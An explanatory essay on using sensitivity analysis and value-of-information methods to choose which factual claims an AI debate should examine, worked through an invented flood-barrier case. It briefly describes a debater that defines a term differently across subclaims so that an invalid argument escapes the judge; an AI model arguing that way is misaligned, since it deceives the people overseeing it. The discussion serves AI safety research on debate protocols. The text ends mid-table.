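# Using value of information and sensitivity analysis to choose which factual claims to debate

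## When a factual dispute matters to a decision

Decision analysis, which took shape in American universities in the 1950s and 1960s, is a family of methods for choosing between options when the facts are uncertain and the goals conflict. Analysts rarely have the time or money to study every uncertain fact, so they have to pick the ones worth studying. Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes when one uncertain quantity changes, and value-of-information analysis estimates how much a decision-maker would gain by learning that quantity before choosing.

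In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, who decides which one won. The answer to a hard question can rest on hundreds of smaller claims, far more than a judge could check, so the debate can examine only some of them. When the question is what to do, the methods of decision analysis seem like a natural way to choose those claims. Whether they suit this purpose depends first on what it means for a disputed fact to matter.

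### Expected utility

The usual rule in decision analysis is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the rule through a walker who wonders whether to take an umbrella. She has two acts open to her, the weather has two states, and each pairing of act and state leads to an outcome. Every outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is by her own preferences. The expected utility of an act A is the average of those numbers, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability:

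EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if she chooses A, and U(o) is its utility.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Her utility is 5 if she stays dry with the umbrella, 0 if she gets wet, and 10 if she stays dry without it. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it yields an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it would yield 4 and leaving it would yield 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it, even though the chance of rain and her ranking of the three outcomes are the same.

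"Rain will fall today" is a factual claim, a statement about how the world is or will be that someone can assign a probability to. How much dampness the walker would accept to keep her hands free depends on her value weights, the stated rates at which she trades one good against another. Meteorologists can improve the estimate of the probability of rain, but they have no special standing on how much she minds getting wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that it is unclear whether a uniquely correct way of trading goods against each other exists, so someone has to state the weights.

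The probabilities can come from judgement too. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalled that his colleagues in the statistics department at Columbia University in the 1950s were so hostile to judgmental probabilities that he kept his own approval of them quiet. He and his students later collected such probabilities from design engineers and marketing specialists, many of them at DuPont and Ford. The experts were overconfident. The ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. He kept using their judgements, reasoning that the alternative was to use none. In the summer of 1964 he reviewed reports at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and found that they often neglected competing objectives and focused on what was easy to measure at the expense of what was not.

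People who argue about technology often confuse facts with weights. Hammond (1980) complained that this confusion wastes technical expertise on bitter, fruitless disputes. One proposed remedy was a "science court", a panel of judges that would hear arguments over disputed scientific facts. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, illustrated it with a dispute over apple juice, in which an opponent claims that drinking five gallons per person per year does harm and proponents deny it. The court's finding on the harm would not settle how much harm justifies a ban, which is a question about weights. Mazur also pointed out that it is intrinsically difficult to demonstrate the absence of an effect, so even a purely factual dispute can take a court a long time. It is therefore worth asking beforehand whether the answer would change the decision.

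### Disputes that can change the choice, and disputes that cannot

Suppose the walker hears two weather forecasters, one who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and one who puts it at 0.9. Under the original utilities, taking the umbrella is worth 5 whichever forecaster is right, while leaving it at home is worth 4 if the first is right and 1 if the second is. She should take it in both cases, so the disagreement doesn't affect her decision. Under the changed utilities, her decision depends on which forecaster is right. At 0.6 she should leave the umbrella, which is worth 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it. At 0.9 she should take it, because leaving it is worth only 2.6.

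So nobody can tell from a factual dispute alone whether it matters to a decision. With the weights fixed, it matters only if some answer to it would change the choice. If every answer on the table leads to the same option, the decision-maker can leave the dispute open and lose nothing on this decision. (She might lose something on another one. A farmer could care a lot about the difference between 0.6 and 0.9.)

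The idea is old among decision analysts. Howard applied it to attitudes to risk in a 1968 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Parties to a joint decision may differ in how much they would pay to avoid a gamble, which is closer to a disagreement about values than about facts. Howard advised computing the best policy for each attitude. He wrote that the same policy is often best across the whole range of attitudes the parties hold, in which case they have no reason to argue about their differences. Similarly, he wanted analysts to screen variables throughout a study, because the later stages could take ten times as much computing per run as the earlier ones, and carrying every possibly relevant variable through all of them was unrealistic.

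A claim that passes the test is commonly called a "crux". Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, described a technique for two people who disagree about some statement A. They look for a second statement B that they also disagree about, where each would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught it at workshops. Its stock example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms, where B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. If B is too vague to check, the pair look for a statement C that their views on B depend on, and so on until they reach something they can research or test. Sabien contrasts this with sitting through ten minutes of proof for a side point that could never have changed your mind.

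Taken literally, the double-crux conditions are demanding, because they require A to be true if B is true and false if B is false. People usually have several reasons for a belief. Sabien allows for this, and mentions people who find they have about eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough. In that case no single claim is a crux, though the group is.

For a decision, a looser definition is enough: a crux is a claim whose settlement would change the conclusion or the choice. This definition needs only one decision-maker with stated weights, and the two people arguing need not be open to persuasion. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) apply a similar definition to language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They run a model many times on the same question and call a sub-question a crux if the runs disagree on it and a different answer might have changed the conclusion.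 Their example is whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. The airline's cash position is obviously important, but it is not a crux if every run holds the same belief about it. How much to make of a rival airline's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the runs differ on it. Importance to the subject is therefore a poor guide to whether a claim is a crux, because people may already agree on a central claim, and settling a hotly disputed one may not affect the decision.

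### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. After seeing the whole exchange, a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

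*AI safety via debate* gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. Alice also may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because by then Bali has beaten Alaska, and a debater who switches arguments loses.

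The full argument for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path can represent the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each has every incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point. They compare debate to Go, where an amateur who could never assess the moves can still count the final score and learn something about which player was better.

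It is unsettled how well debate works with real judges. In the 2018 paper's one small experiment, debaters who revealed pixels of a handwritten digit raised a classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw only six pixels. Later results are weaker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports two studies with human debaters and human judges in which debate did not significantly improve accuracy. It also reports that when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate does not significantly beat asking the weaker model that serves as judge. Choosing claims well is no use if debate does not help the judge, so any case for a selection method has to assume that hearing a claim argued makes the judge at least somewhat better at judging it.

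In recursive debate, a debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the debate continues on one of them. A debater then breaks that subclaim down, and so on, until one is simple enough to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system, acting as reviewer, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, saying that the library doesn't behave as the first system assumed. The first system cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the documentation covers a different version from the one in use. The judge now has to check only a version number and doesn't need to read the rest of the program.

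This saves the judge a great deal of time, but it can hide flaws in the overall argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a debater who defines the same term differently in different subclaims. Each subclaim looks sound, but the argument as a whole is invalid, and a human judge who sees only the last subclaim might never notice.

Protocols differ on whether the debater who made the argument or the opponent chooses the subclaim, but the choice usually follows where a debater expects to expose an error. For some questions, that is the right approach. Irving and colleagues show how to debate the number of primes below some enormous number. One debater states the total and the count for half the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too, so the debate can follow the error down to a single number. Any wrong count there defeats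 the debater's claim. When the judge is making a decision, however, a debater can be badly wrong about a quantity and still recommend the right option, and spending the session exposing that error would not change the decision.

### The flood barrier

A small invented case is enough to make the problem concrete. A town may build a flood barrier. A severe flood would do $100 million of damage, the barrier costs $20 million, and building it destroys some wetland. In millions of dollars,

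net benefit = 100 × p × e − 20 − w × H

p is the chance of a severe flood over the barrier's life, e is the share of the damage the barrier would prevent, and H is the number of hectares of wetland lost. The value weight w is 0.1, so the town counts losing a hectare as equal to losing $100,000. Not building has a net benefit of zero.

The town council has settled w, so the debaters may dispute only the three facts. Alice argues for the barrier and Bob argues against it. The judge finds them equally credible, gives even odds on each dispute, and treats the three disputes as independent.

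| Disputed quantity | Alice | Bob | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a severe flood | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| e, share of damage prevented | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| H, hectares of wetland lost | 20 | 80 | 50 |

If Alice is right about everything, the net benefit is 54 − 20 − 2 = +32. If Bob is right about everything, it is 14 − 20 − 8 = −14. The judge's expected net benefit is 100 × 0.4 × 0.8 − 20 − 0.1 × 50 = +7. Multiplying the averages of p and e is valid because the judge treats them as independent. Since the expected net benefit is positive, the town builds.

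That result depends on the weight the council gives the wetland. At $300,000 a hectare, the wetland would count for 15 instead of 5, the expected figure would fall to −3, and the town would not build, even though the facts would be the same.

The case rests on two simplifications that might not hold for real towns. The first is that money equals utility, so losing $100 million is exactly a hundred times as bad as losing $1 million. This is doubtful for a town that such a loss would ruin. The second is that either Alice or Bob has the right number on each question. E. C. Capen, an oil-company analyst whose 1976 paper appears in Howard and Matheson's collection, asked more than 1,200 people, mostly petroleum engineers, to give ranges for the answers to ten factual questions. The true answers fell outside their ranges about 68% of the time, almost regardless of whether he had asked for ranges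 that should contain 30% or 98% of the answers. If two people disagree over whether a number is 0.2 or 0.6, the true value could easily be lower or higher than both.

Even within these limits, the judge may have time to hear only one of the three disputes in full, and would have to choose which. Settling p would require going through flood records and climate projections, settling e would require engineering tests, and settling H would require an ecological survey. The debaters are furthest apart on the wetland, where Bob's figure is four times Alice's. Her figure for the flood risk is three times his, and their figures for the barrier's effectiveness differ by less than a third.

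## Switchover points and tornado diagrams

One way to choose between the three disputes is to work backwards from the town's decision. The judge expects the barrier to have a net benefit of $7 million, so the judge can ask how wrong each estimate would have to be before the barrier stopped being worth building.

### Finding the switchover point

A switchover point is the value of an uncertain quantity at which the best option changes. To find one, an analyst holds every other quantity at its base value, meaning the best single estimate, and solves for the value at which two options tie. In the flood case the base values are the judge's averages. Not building has a net benefit of zero, so the tie comes where the barrier's net benefit is also zero. For the chance of a severe flood,

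100 × p × 0.8 − 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 0

80p = 25

p = 0.3125

The town should build if the chance of a severe flood is above 0.3125, and not if it is below. The same steps give switchover points of 0.625 for the share of damage prevented and 120 hectares for the wetland lost. With all three facts at their averages, the switchover point for the value weight is w = 0.24, or $240,000 a hectare, where the barrier and the status quo tie.

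| Quantity | Base value | Switchover point | Disputed range | Switchover inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a severe flood | 0.4 | 0.3125 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Yes |
| e, share of damage prevented | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.7 to 0.9 | No |
| H, hectares of wetland lost | 50 | 120 | 20 to 80 | No |

Only the flood risk has a disputed range that contains its switchover point. Even if Bob won the argument about the wetland, the town would still build, because 80 hectares is well short of the switchover point of 120.

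With more than two options, the best one can tie with any of its rivals, and the nearest tie matters most. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) compares three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. Their expected losses are €5.31 million, €0.84 million and €0.12 million respectively, so the middle system has the lowest total, €15.84 million. If its expected losses rose, it would tie first with the most expensive system, at €2.12 million, and then with the cheapest, at €3.31 million.

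### Building a tornado diagram

A tornado diagram is a bar chart showing how far the result moves as each quantity varies over its range, with the longest bar on top. To draw the bar for the flood risk, the analyst keeps e at 0.8 and H at 50 and calculates the net benefit at each end of the disputed range. The bar runs from 16 − 20 − 5 = −9 at Bob's 0.2 to 48 − 20 − 5 = +23 at Alice's 0.6.

For the share of damage prevented, p goes back to 0.4. Bob's 0.7 gives 28 − 20 − 5 = +3 and Alice's 0.9 gives 36 − 20 − 5 = +11. For the wetland, Bob's 80 hectares gives 32 − 20 − 8 = +4 and Alice's 20 gives 32 − 20 − 2 = +10. Sorted by length, in millions of dollars, the bars look like this:

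```
                              0
flood chance p       =========|=======================    -9 to +23
share prevented e             |  =========                +3 to +11
hectares lost H               |   =======                 +4 to +10
```

The debaters' figures differ proportionally most for the wetland, yet it has the shortest bar. Their 60-hectare gap changes the net benefit by only $6 million because the council values each hectare at $100,000.

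An analyst also has to decide which quantities deserve a bar. The chance of a severe flood, p, gets one because debaters can argue about it. A bar for whether the flood happens would be the longest, running from −25 without a flood to +55 with one, but the analyst should leave it out because no debate held today can settle that question. Straub and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from inherent randomness, such as the highest water level a levee will ever face, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, such as how much water the levee can withstand. They consider sensitivity to randomness often irrelevant because decision-makers can't reduce it.

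### Long bars that never cross zero

The length of a bar shows how much the result would change, but the choice would change only if the bar crosses zero. In the flood case the longest bar is the only one that crosses zero, but this follows from how the example is set up. The net benefit changes linearly with each quantity, and each base value is halfway between the two debaters' figures, so every bar extends equally far on both sides of +7. A longer bar therefore always crosses zero if a shorter one does.

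This pattern fails if the numbers change slightly. Suppose that Bob puts the chance of a flood at 0.35 and Alice puts it at 0.85, and the judge thinks Bob is nine times as likely to be right. On the wetland, Alice says 30 hectares and Bob says 130, and the judge thinks Alice is four times as likely to be right. The averages are still 0.4 and 50 hectares, so the expected net benefit is still +7. The bar for the flood risk now runs from +3 to +43, and the bar for the wetland runs from −1 to +9. The flood bar is four times as long, but the town should build at both ends of it, while the wetland bar crosses zero. A judge who picked the longest bar would spend the session on a dispute that could not change the decision by itself.

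Felli and Hazen's *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999) describes the usual way to read a tornado diagram. The analyst sets a payoff threshold in advance, and if a quantity's bar extends past it, the decision may be sensitive to that quantity. In the flood case the threshold is zero.

A tornado diagram meant to guide a choice should plot the difference between the options. Suppose the town expects to lose between $10 million and $90 million to storms in a district the barrier would not protect. This loss would have a very long bar on a chart of the town's total losses, but no bar on a chart of the difference between building and not building, because the town loses the same amount either way.

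Straub and colleagues give a real example of this distinction. Earlier studies had identified three possible sites for an underground nuclear waste repository in Switzerland, and one criterion for choosing between them was the probability that erosion would expose the repository within a million years. Some geological factors may shift that probability a lot without changing which site is best. Others may shift it less but be more likely to change the ranking, and Straub and colleagues want further analysis to focus on those.

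### The value weight as a variable

So far the council's weight of $100,000 a hectare has been fixed. If w stays in the equation as an unknown, the switchover point for the flood risk becomes

p = (20 + 50w) / 80 = 0.25 + 0.625w

On a graph with w along the bottom and p up the side, this is a straight line that rises from p = 0.25. The town should build only above the line. The disputed range for p is a horizontal band from 0.2 to 0.6, and the line stays inside it until w reaches 0.56. If the council valued the wetland at more than $560,000 a hectare and the other two facts stayed at their averages, the town should not build even if Alice were right about the flood risk.

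The same rearrangement gives e = 0.5 + 1.25w for the share of damage prevented and H = 12/w for the wetland. Together, the three formulas show which factual disputes could change the choice at each weight.

| Value of a hectare | Switchover for p | Switchover for e | Switchover for H | Disputes that could change the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 120 | p |
| $200,000 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 60 | p, e, H |
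| $300,000 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 40 | p, e, H |
| $400,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 30 | p, H |
| $700,000 | 0.69 | above 1 | 17 | none |

At a weight of $200,000 a hectare, resolving any of the three disputes could change the decision. At $400,000, the barrier would have to prevent all of the damage to break even, which neither debater claims, so its effectiveness is not worth debating. At $700,000, no single finding within the disputed ranges would make the barrier worth building. The facts worth debating therefore depend on the weight, and until someone states it, we can't tell whether an ecological survey would be useful.

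The graph can also show that settling the flood risk would bring people to agree on the barrier even if they still value the wetland differently. Suppose one councillor values a hectare at $50,000 and another at $400,000. Their switchover points for the flood risk are about 0.28 and 0.50. Before the debate they disagree about the barrier, because the judge's average of 0.4 lies between those two points. If the debate shows that Bob is right, at 0.2, both will vote against the barrier, and if it shows that Alice is right, at 0.6, both will vote for it.

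### Varying two quantities together

A one-way analysis changes one quantity and holds the rest fixed, while a two-way analysis changes two and shows every combination at which the options tie. The graph of p against w is a two-way analysis of a fact and a value.

The same method works for two facts at once. With the wetland at 50 hectares and w at 0.1, the barrier breaks even when p × e = 0.25. If Bob is right that p is 0.2, the barrier would have to prevent 125% of the damage, which is impossible, so its effectiveness doesn't matter. If Alice is right that p is 0.6, it needs to prevent only about 42%, far below either debater's figure, so its effectiveness doesn't matter then either. But if the flood risk p is between about 0.28 and 0.36, the choice depends on whether Alice or Bob is right about e. At p = 0.3, for example, the barrier breaks even at e = 0.83. The bar for e in the tornado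 diagram didn't show this because it held p at 0.4.

Doctors have used both kinds of analysis on treatment choices. Felli and Hazen re-examine a 1987 study by Plante, Piccirillo and Sofferman of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. Surgery followed by radiation came out best, with an expected 108 additional quality-adjusted weeks of survival. Plante and colleagues varied four quantities one at a time, including the risk of dying in surgery, and drew three two-way graphs. Two of the graphs plotted quality of life after surgery, one against quality of life after radiation and the other against how much the combined treatment improves the odds of disease-free survival. A clinical trial could settle how well the combined treatment works, but how much a week of life after surgery is worth depends largely on the patient. Plante and colleagues concluded that the choice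 was quite sensitive to the benefit of combining the treatments, somewhat sensitive to both quality-of-life figures, and insensitive to the weeks of life that patients effectively lose to the operation.

### Official uses

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, calls a switchover point a "switching value". This is the value that a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being value for money. Analysts might calculate when the preferred option would become less attractive than another on the shortlist, or when its net social value would turn negative. At a minimum, they must do a sensitivity analysis, calculate switching values for the preferred option, and present the results with the appraisal. HM Treasury requires government departments to follow the guidance for proposals that involve significant public spending.

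HM Treasury also recommends switching values for benefits that nobody can put a price on. The analyst works out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then uses past evidence to explain whether that figure is likely. The town could do the same if its council refused to put a price on the wetland. The barrier is $12 million ahead before counting the wetland, so at 50 hectares the council only has to decide whether a hectare is worth more or less than $240,000, which is easier than naming an exact price.

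The guidance also comes close to varying a value weight when it says that analysts may count a pound that goes to a poorer household as worth more than a pound that goes to a richer one. HM Treasury's formula divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power 1.3, so a pound for a group on half the national median counts as about £2.50. Analysts who apply these weights must also present the unweighted figures, so readers can see whether the preferred option depends on the extra weight given to poorer households.

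Circular A-4, issued by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how federal agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version tells agencies to carry out a "threshold" or "break-even" analysis when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important. This means working out how small the value of the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. OMB revised the circular in 2023 but, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text.

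The circular is a weak guide to what agencies do. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* reports that many agencies fail to comply with the circular's analytical requirements, citing OMB's own reports to Congress. In October 2025, a senior OMB official dropped the requirement for regulatory analysis for rules deemed "facially unlawful", according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*.

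Researchers who work on clinical guidelines have developed the idea furthest. Their recommendations often rest on network meta-analysis, which pools trials of several treatments to compare them all. Many of the trials may be biased, and the usual response is to grade the quality of the evidence. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, instead ask how large the bias would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. They tried this on analyses of treatments for weight loss and osteoporosis. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) gives efficient formulas for the smallest change to the data that would alter the decision, whether the change is to a single study or to the pooled comparison between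 two treatments.

*Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* applies the method to preventing accidents among young children at home. Each estimate has an "invariant interval", within which it could shift without changing the recommendation. The researchers compare this with the estimate's credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect. If the credible interval fits inside the invariant interval, imprecision in that estimate does not threaten the recommendation. If it extends beyond the invariant interval, the recommendation may not be robust. Comparing a switchover point with a disputed range works the same way. The method needs a clear decision rule, usually to recommend the treatment with the highest expected effect, just as the flood case needs a stated value for the wetland.

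Weak evidence is therefore not always worth improving. *Psychological interventions for harmful gambling* pooled 52 randomised trials and rated them low or very low in quality, mainly because they lacked blinding, reported randomisation poorly, or had high dropout. The researchers then used threshold analysis to test how much the evidence would have to change before their conclusions did. A debate judge could test a poorly supported claim in the same way.

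### Limits

The bars in a tornado diagram depend on the ranges used to draw them. If Bob had said that the barrier might prevent only half the damage, the low end of the bar for e would fall from +3 to −5, and the dispute would matter. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, as Capen's test of petroleum engineers showed, so bars drawn from expert ranges are probably too short. Debaters might also choose ranges that suit them. A switchover point is safer in this respect because it doesn't depend on the range of its own quantity. Anyone can consider whether e could plausibly be as low as 0.625. But the switchover point does depend on the base values of the other quantities. If the judge's estimate of the flood risk were 0.35 instead of 0.4, the switchover point for e would rise to 0.71, inside the disputed range.

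Changing one quantity at a time also misses joint effects. Bob's figure for the barrier's effectiveness alone leaves the town $3 million ahead, and his figure for the wetland alone leaves it $4 million ahead. Together they give 28 − 20 − 8 = 0, a tie between building and not building. If one more hectare of wetland would be lost, the town should not build, even though neither bar reaches zero. Two-way analysis detects this case, but a decision with twenty uncertain quantities has 190 pairs, and some effects appear only when three or more quantities change at once.

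Finally, neither tool measures how likely a crossing is or what it would cost. The bar for the flood risk runs from −9 to +23 whether the judge gives Bob's figure even odds or one chance in a hundred. Probabilistic sensitivity analysis, which Felli and Hazen also describe, does calculate the probability that each option is best, but it treats a mistake that costs the town $10,000 the same as one that costs it $9 million. Felli and Hazen argue that decision-makers need to know both how likely a change of decision is and how much difference it would make. They also report that conventional sensitivity analyses generally overstate how sensitive a decision is, compared with a measure that combines the two.

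## The value of settling a claim for certain

The expected value of perfect information combines the chance that an answer changes the decision with the gain when it does in one number. That number is in the units used to value the decision's outcomes, which for the flood barrier are millions of dollars.

### Knowing everything before choosing

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, begin with someone who has to choose now. Call her best option a′, the one with the highest expected utility given what she believes. If she first learned that the true state of the world was θ, she would pick the best option for that state, a_θ, and learning θ would gain her

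u(a_θ, θ) − u(a′, θ)

The gain is zero if a′ is also the best option in state θ. It is never negative, because no option beats a_θ in that state. She doesn't yet know which state she will learn about, so she averages the gain over all of them, counting each in proportion to its probability. This average is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = E[max u(a, θ)] − max E[u(a, θ)]

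E means the average over the states, and max means picking the best option a. In the first term she chooses after learning the state, and in the second she chooses without knowing it.

The town has eight possible states, because Alice or Bob may be right on each of the three disputes. The judge thinks all eight are equally likely. The net benefit of building in each one, in millions of dollars, is

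| | e = 0.7, H = 20 | e = 0.7, H = 80 | e = 0.9, H = 20 | e = 0.9, H = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | −8 | −14 | −4 | −10 |
| p = 0.6 | +20 | +14 | +32 | +26 |

If the town chooses now, it builds and expects the average of all eight figures, +7. If it knew the state first, it would build in the four states in the bottom row and do nothing in the other four, so it would expect 92 / 8 = 11.5. The EVPI is the difference, $4.5 million.

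Raiffa and Schlaifer also show that the EVPI equals the expected opportunity loss of choosing now, which is the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of the best one. A town that builds without knowing the facts loses 8, 14, 4 or 10 in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. These losses total 36, so the average over the eight cases is again 4.5.

No study is worth more than the EVPI. In a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, Howard imagined hiring a clairvoyant who could reveal the truth about an uncertain quantity. A company should never pay more for a real experiment than it would pay the clairvoyant. Howard compared the idea to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. The EVPI is usually much easier to calculate than the value of a particular sample, so Raiffa and Schlaifer advised calculating it first and ruling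 out every sample that costs more. In the town's case, no debate about these three facts could be worth more than $4.5 million to this decision.

The cost of the information and the payoff of the decision must be measured in the same unit, but it doesn't have to be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one, who could measure both cost and payoff in patients cured. If the new drug has unpleasant side effects, the director can decide how much higher its cure rate would have to be to make up for them. The director has to supply this figure, called a value weight, before anyone can calculate what a trial is worth.

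### Settling one fact

The judge in the flood case wants to know which of the three disputes to hear, so the judge needs a value for each one. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the gain from learning one fact X, or one group of facts, while the rest stay uncertain:

EVPPI(X) = E_X[max E(u | X)] − max E(u)

To calculate the value of settling X for certain, the analyst finds the expected result of the best option for each possible answer to X. The analyst then averages those results, weighting each by the probability of its answer, and subtracts the expected result of choosing now.

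The ends of each tornado bar are the expected net benefits of building after each answer. For the flood risk, they are −9 and +23. At −9 the town would not build and would get zero, and at +23 it would build. Before the debate, the town expects 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 23 = 11.5 if it will learn p before deciding and 7 if it won't, so EVPPI(p) is 4.5. For the share of damage prevented, the ends are +3 and +11. The town would build either way, so learning e leaves its expected net benefit at 7 and EVPPI(e) is 0. For the wetland, the ends are +4 and +10, so EVPPI(H) is also 0.

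Felli and Hazen point out that the same number is a product of two others:

EVPPI(X) = probability that learning X changes the choice × average gain when it does

Settling the flood risk has a 0.5 chance of changing the town's decision, in which case the town would avoid an expected loss of 9. Settling either of the other two disputes would not change the decision.

The judge can now drop e and H, because EVPPI(p) equals the EVPI for all three facts. The two zeros would not always be enough to justify this, since a claim that is worth nothing alone may be worth something in combination with others. But once the judge knows p, learning more about the barrier's effectiveness or the wetland cannot add to the expected result. The table of eight states shows why, as every figure in the top row is negative and every figure in the bottom row is positive.

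Intuition can be a poor guide to these rankings. In Howard's paper, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or its rivals' lowest bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own costs would raise that by only 1/96, but knowing the rivals' lowest bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it. The rivals' bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs, yet it is 27 times as valuable to know. A company that knows this bid can decide whether to win the contract by bidding just below it.

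Howard was arguing against people who wanted to use Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, so if a person is as likely to lose all their assets on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, the two events carry the same amount of information. A judge who always picked the claim with the most uncertain answer would make a similar mistake, because uncertainty alone doesn't account for how the answer will be used.

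### How the judge's beliefs affect the value

So far the judge has given Alice and Bob even odds. Let q be the judge's credence that Bob is right about the flood risk, meaning the probability the judge gives to p = 0.2. Building then has an expected net benefit of

23(1 − q) − 9q = 23 − 32q

This is zero at q = 23/32, or about 0.719. Below that the town builds, and the debate can help only by showing that Bob is right, which saves 9 with probability q. Above it the town doesn't build, and the debate can help only by showing that Alice is right, which gains 23 with probability 1 − q. So

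EVPPI(p) = 9q, if q is at most 0.719

EVPPI(p) = 23(1 − q), if q is higher

| Credence that Bob is right | Choice without a debate | EVPPI(p), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | build | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | build | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | build | 4.5 |
| 0.719 | indifferent | 6.47 |
| 0.90 | do not build | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | do not build | 0.23 |

The tornado bar for the flood risk is the same in every row, but the value of settling the dispute varies from $90,000 to almost $6.5 million. It is highest when the judge is indifferent between building and not building. The town would gain more by building if Alice's figure is right than it would lose if Bob's is, so the judge is indifferent at 72% confidence in Bob, rather than at q = 0.5, where the judge is least sure who is right about the flood risk.

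Bickel's *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (2008) reports more general results of the same kind. Mehrez and Stulman proved in 1982 that, in a choice between two options, perfect information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between them, provided that the distribution of possible results shifts up or down without changing shape. Delquié proved the same result in 2008 under a weaker condition. However, Gould showed in 1974 that greater uncertainty does not necessarily make information more valuable.

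A judge's credence can shift during a debate, which changes the value of settling each claim, so a ranking made at the start of a session can be out of date by the middle. Suppose the opening statements move q from 0.5 to 0.7. Settling the flood risk is now worth 6.3 instead of 4.5. The other two disputes, which were worth nothing before, now have EVPPI(e) = 1.3 and EVPPI(H) = 1.2, because the town is so close to indifference that settling either one could change its choice. If the opening statements had moved q to 0.9, settling the flood risk would be worth only 2.3.

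Choosing which claim to debate depends on the judge's starting beliefs, just as deciding whether to take a sample does. Raiffa and Schlaifer stress that when only one sample is possible, the decision whether to take it always depends critically on starting beliefs, even though the data from a large sample often overwhelm them. They call it an "unavoidable responsibility" to state those beliefs as accurately as possible, however much the decision-maker would like more evidence first.

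The judge could also believe that neither debater has the right figure. Suppose the judge thinks every value of p between 0 and 0.8 is equally likely. The average is still 0.4 and the switchover point is still 0.3125. The chance that p is below that point is about 0.39, and the average loss from building in those cases is 12.5, so EVPPI(p) is 4.9. In this case, replacing the two rival figures with a wide range hardly changes the value of the debate.

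### How the value weight affects it

If q returns to 0.5 and only the weight on the wetland changes, from $100,000 a hectare to $300,000, the town doesn't build. A debate can then help only if it gives the town a reason to build.

If Alice is right about the flood risk, building is worth 48 − 20 − 15 = +13, so EVPPI(p) is 0.5 × 13 = 6.5. If she is right about the wetland, building is worth 32 − 20 − 6 = +6, so EVPPI(H) is 0.5 × 6 = 3. If she is right about the barrier's effectiveness, building is worth 36 − 20 − 15 = +1, so EVPPI(e) is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An ecological survey is now worth up to $3 million to the council, where before it was worth nothing, although nobody has learned anything about the wetland.

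| Value of a hectare | Expected net benefit of building | EVPPI(p) | EVPPI(e) | EVPPI(H) |
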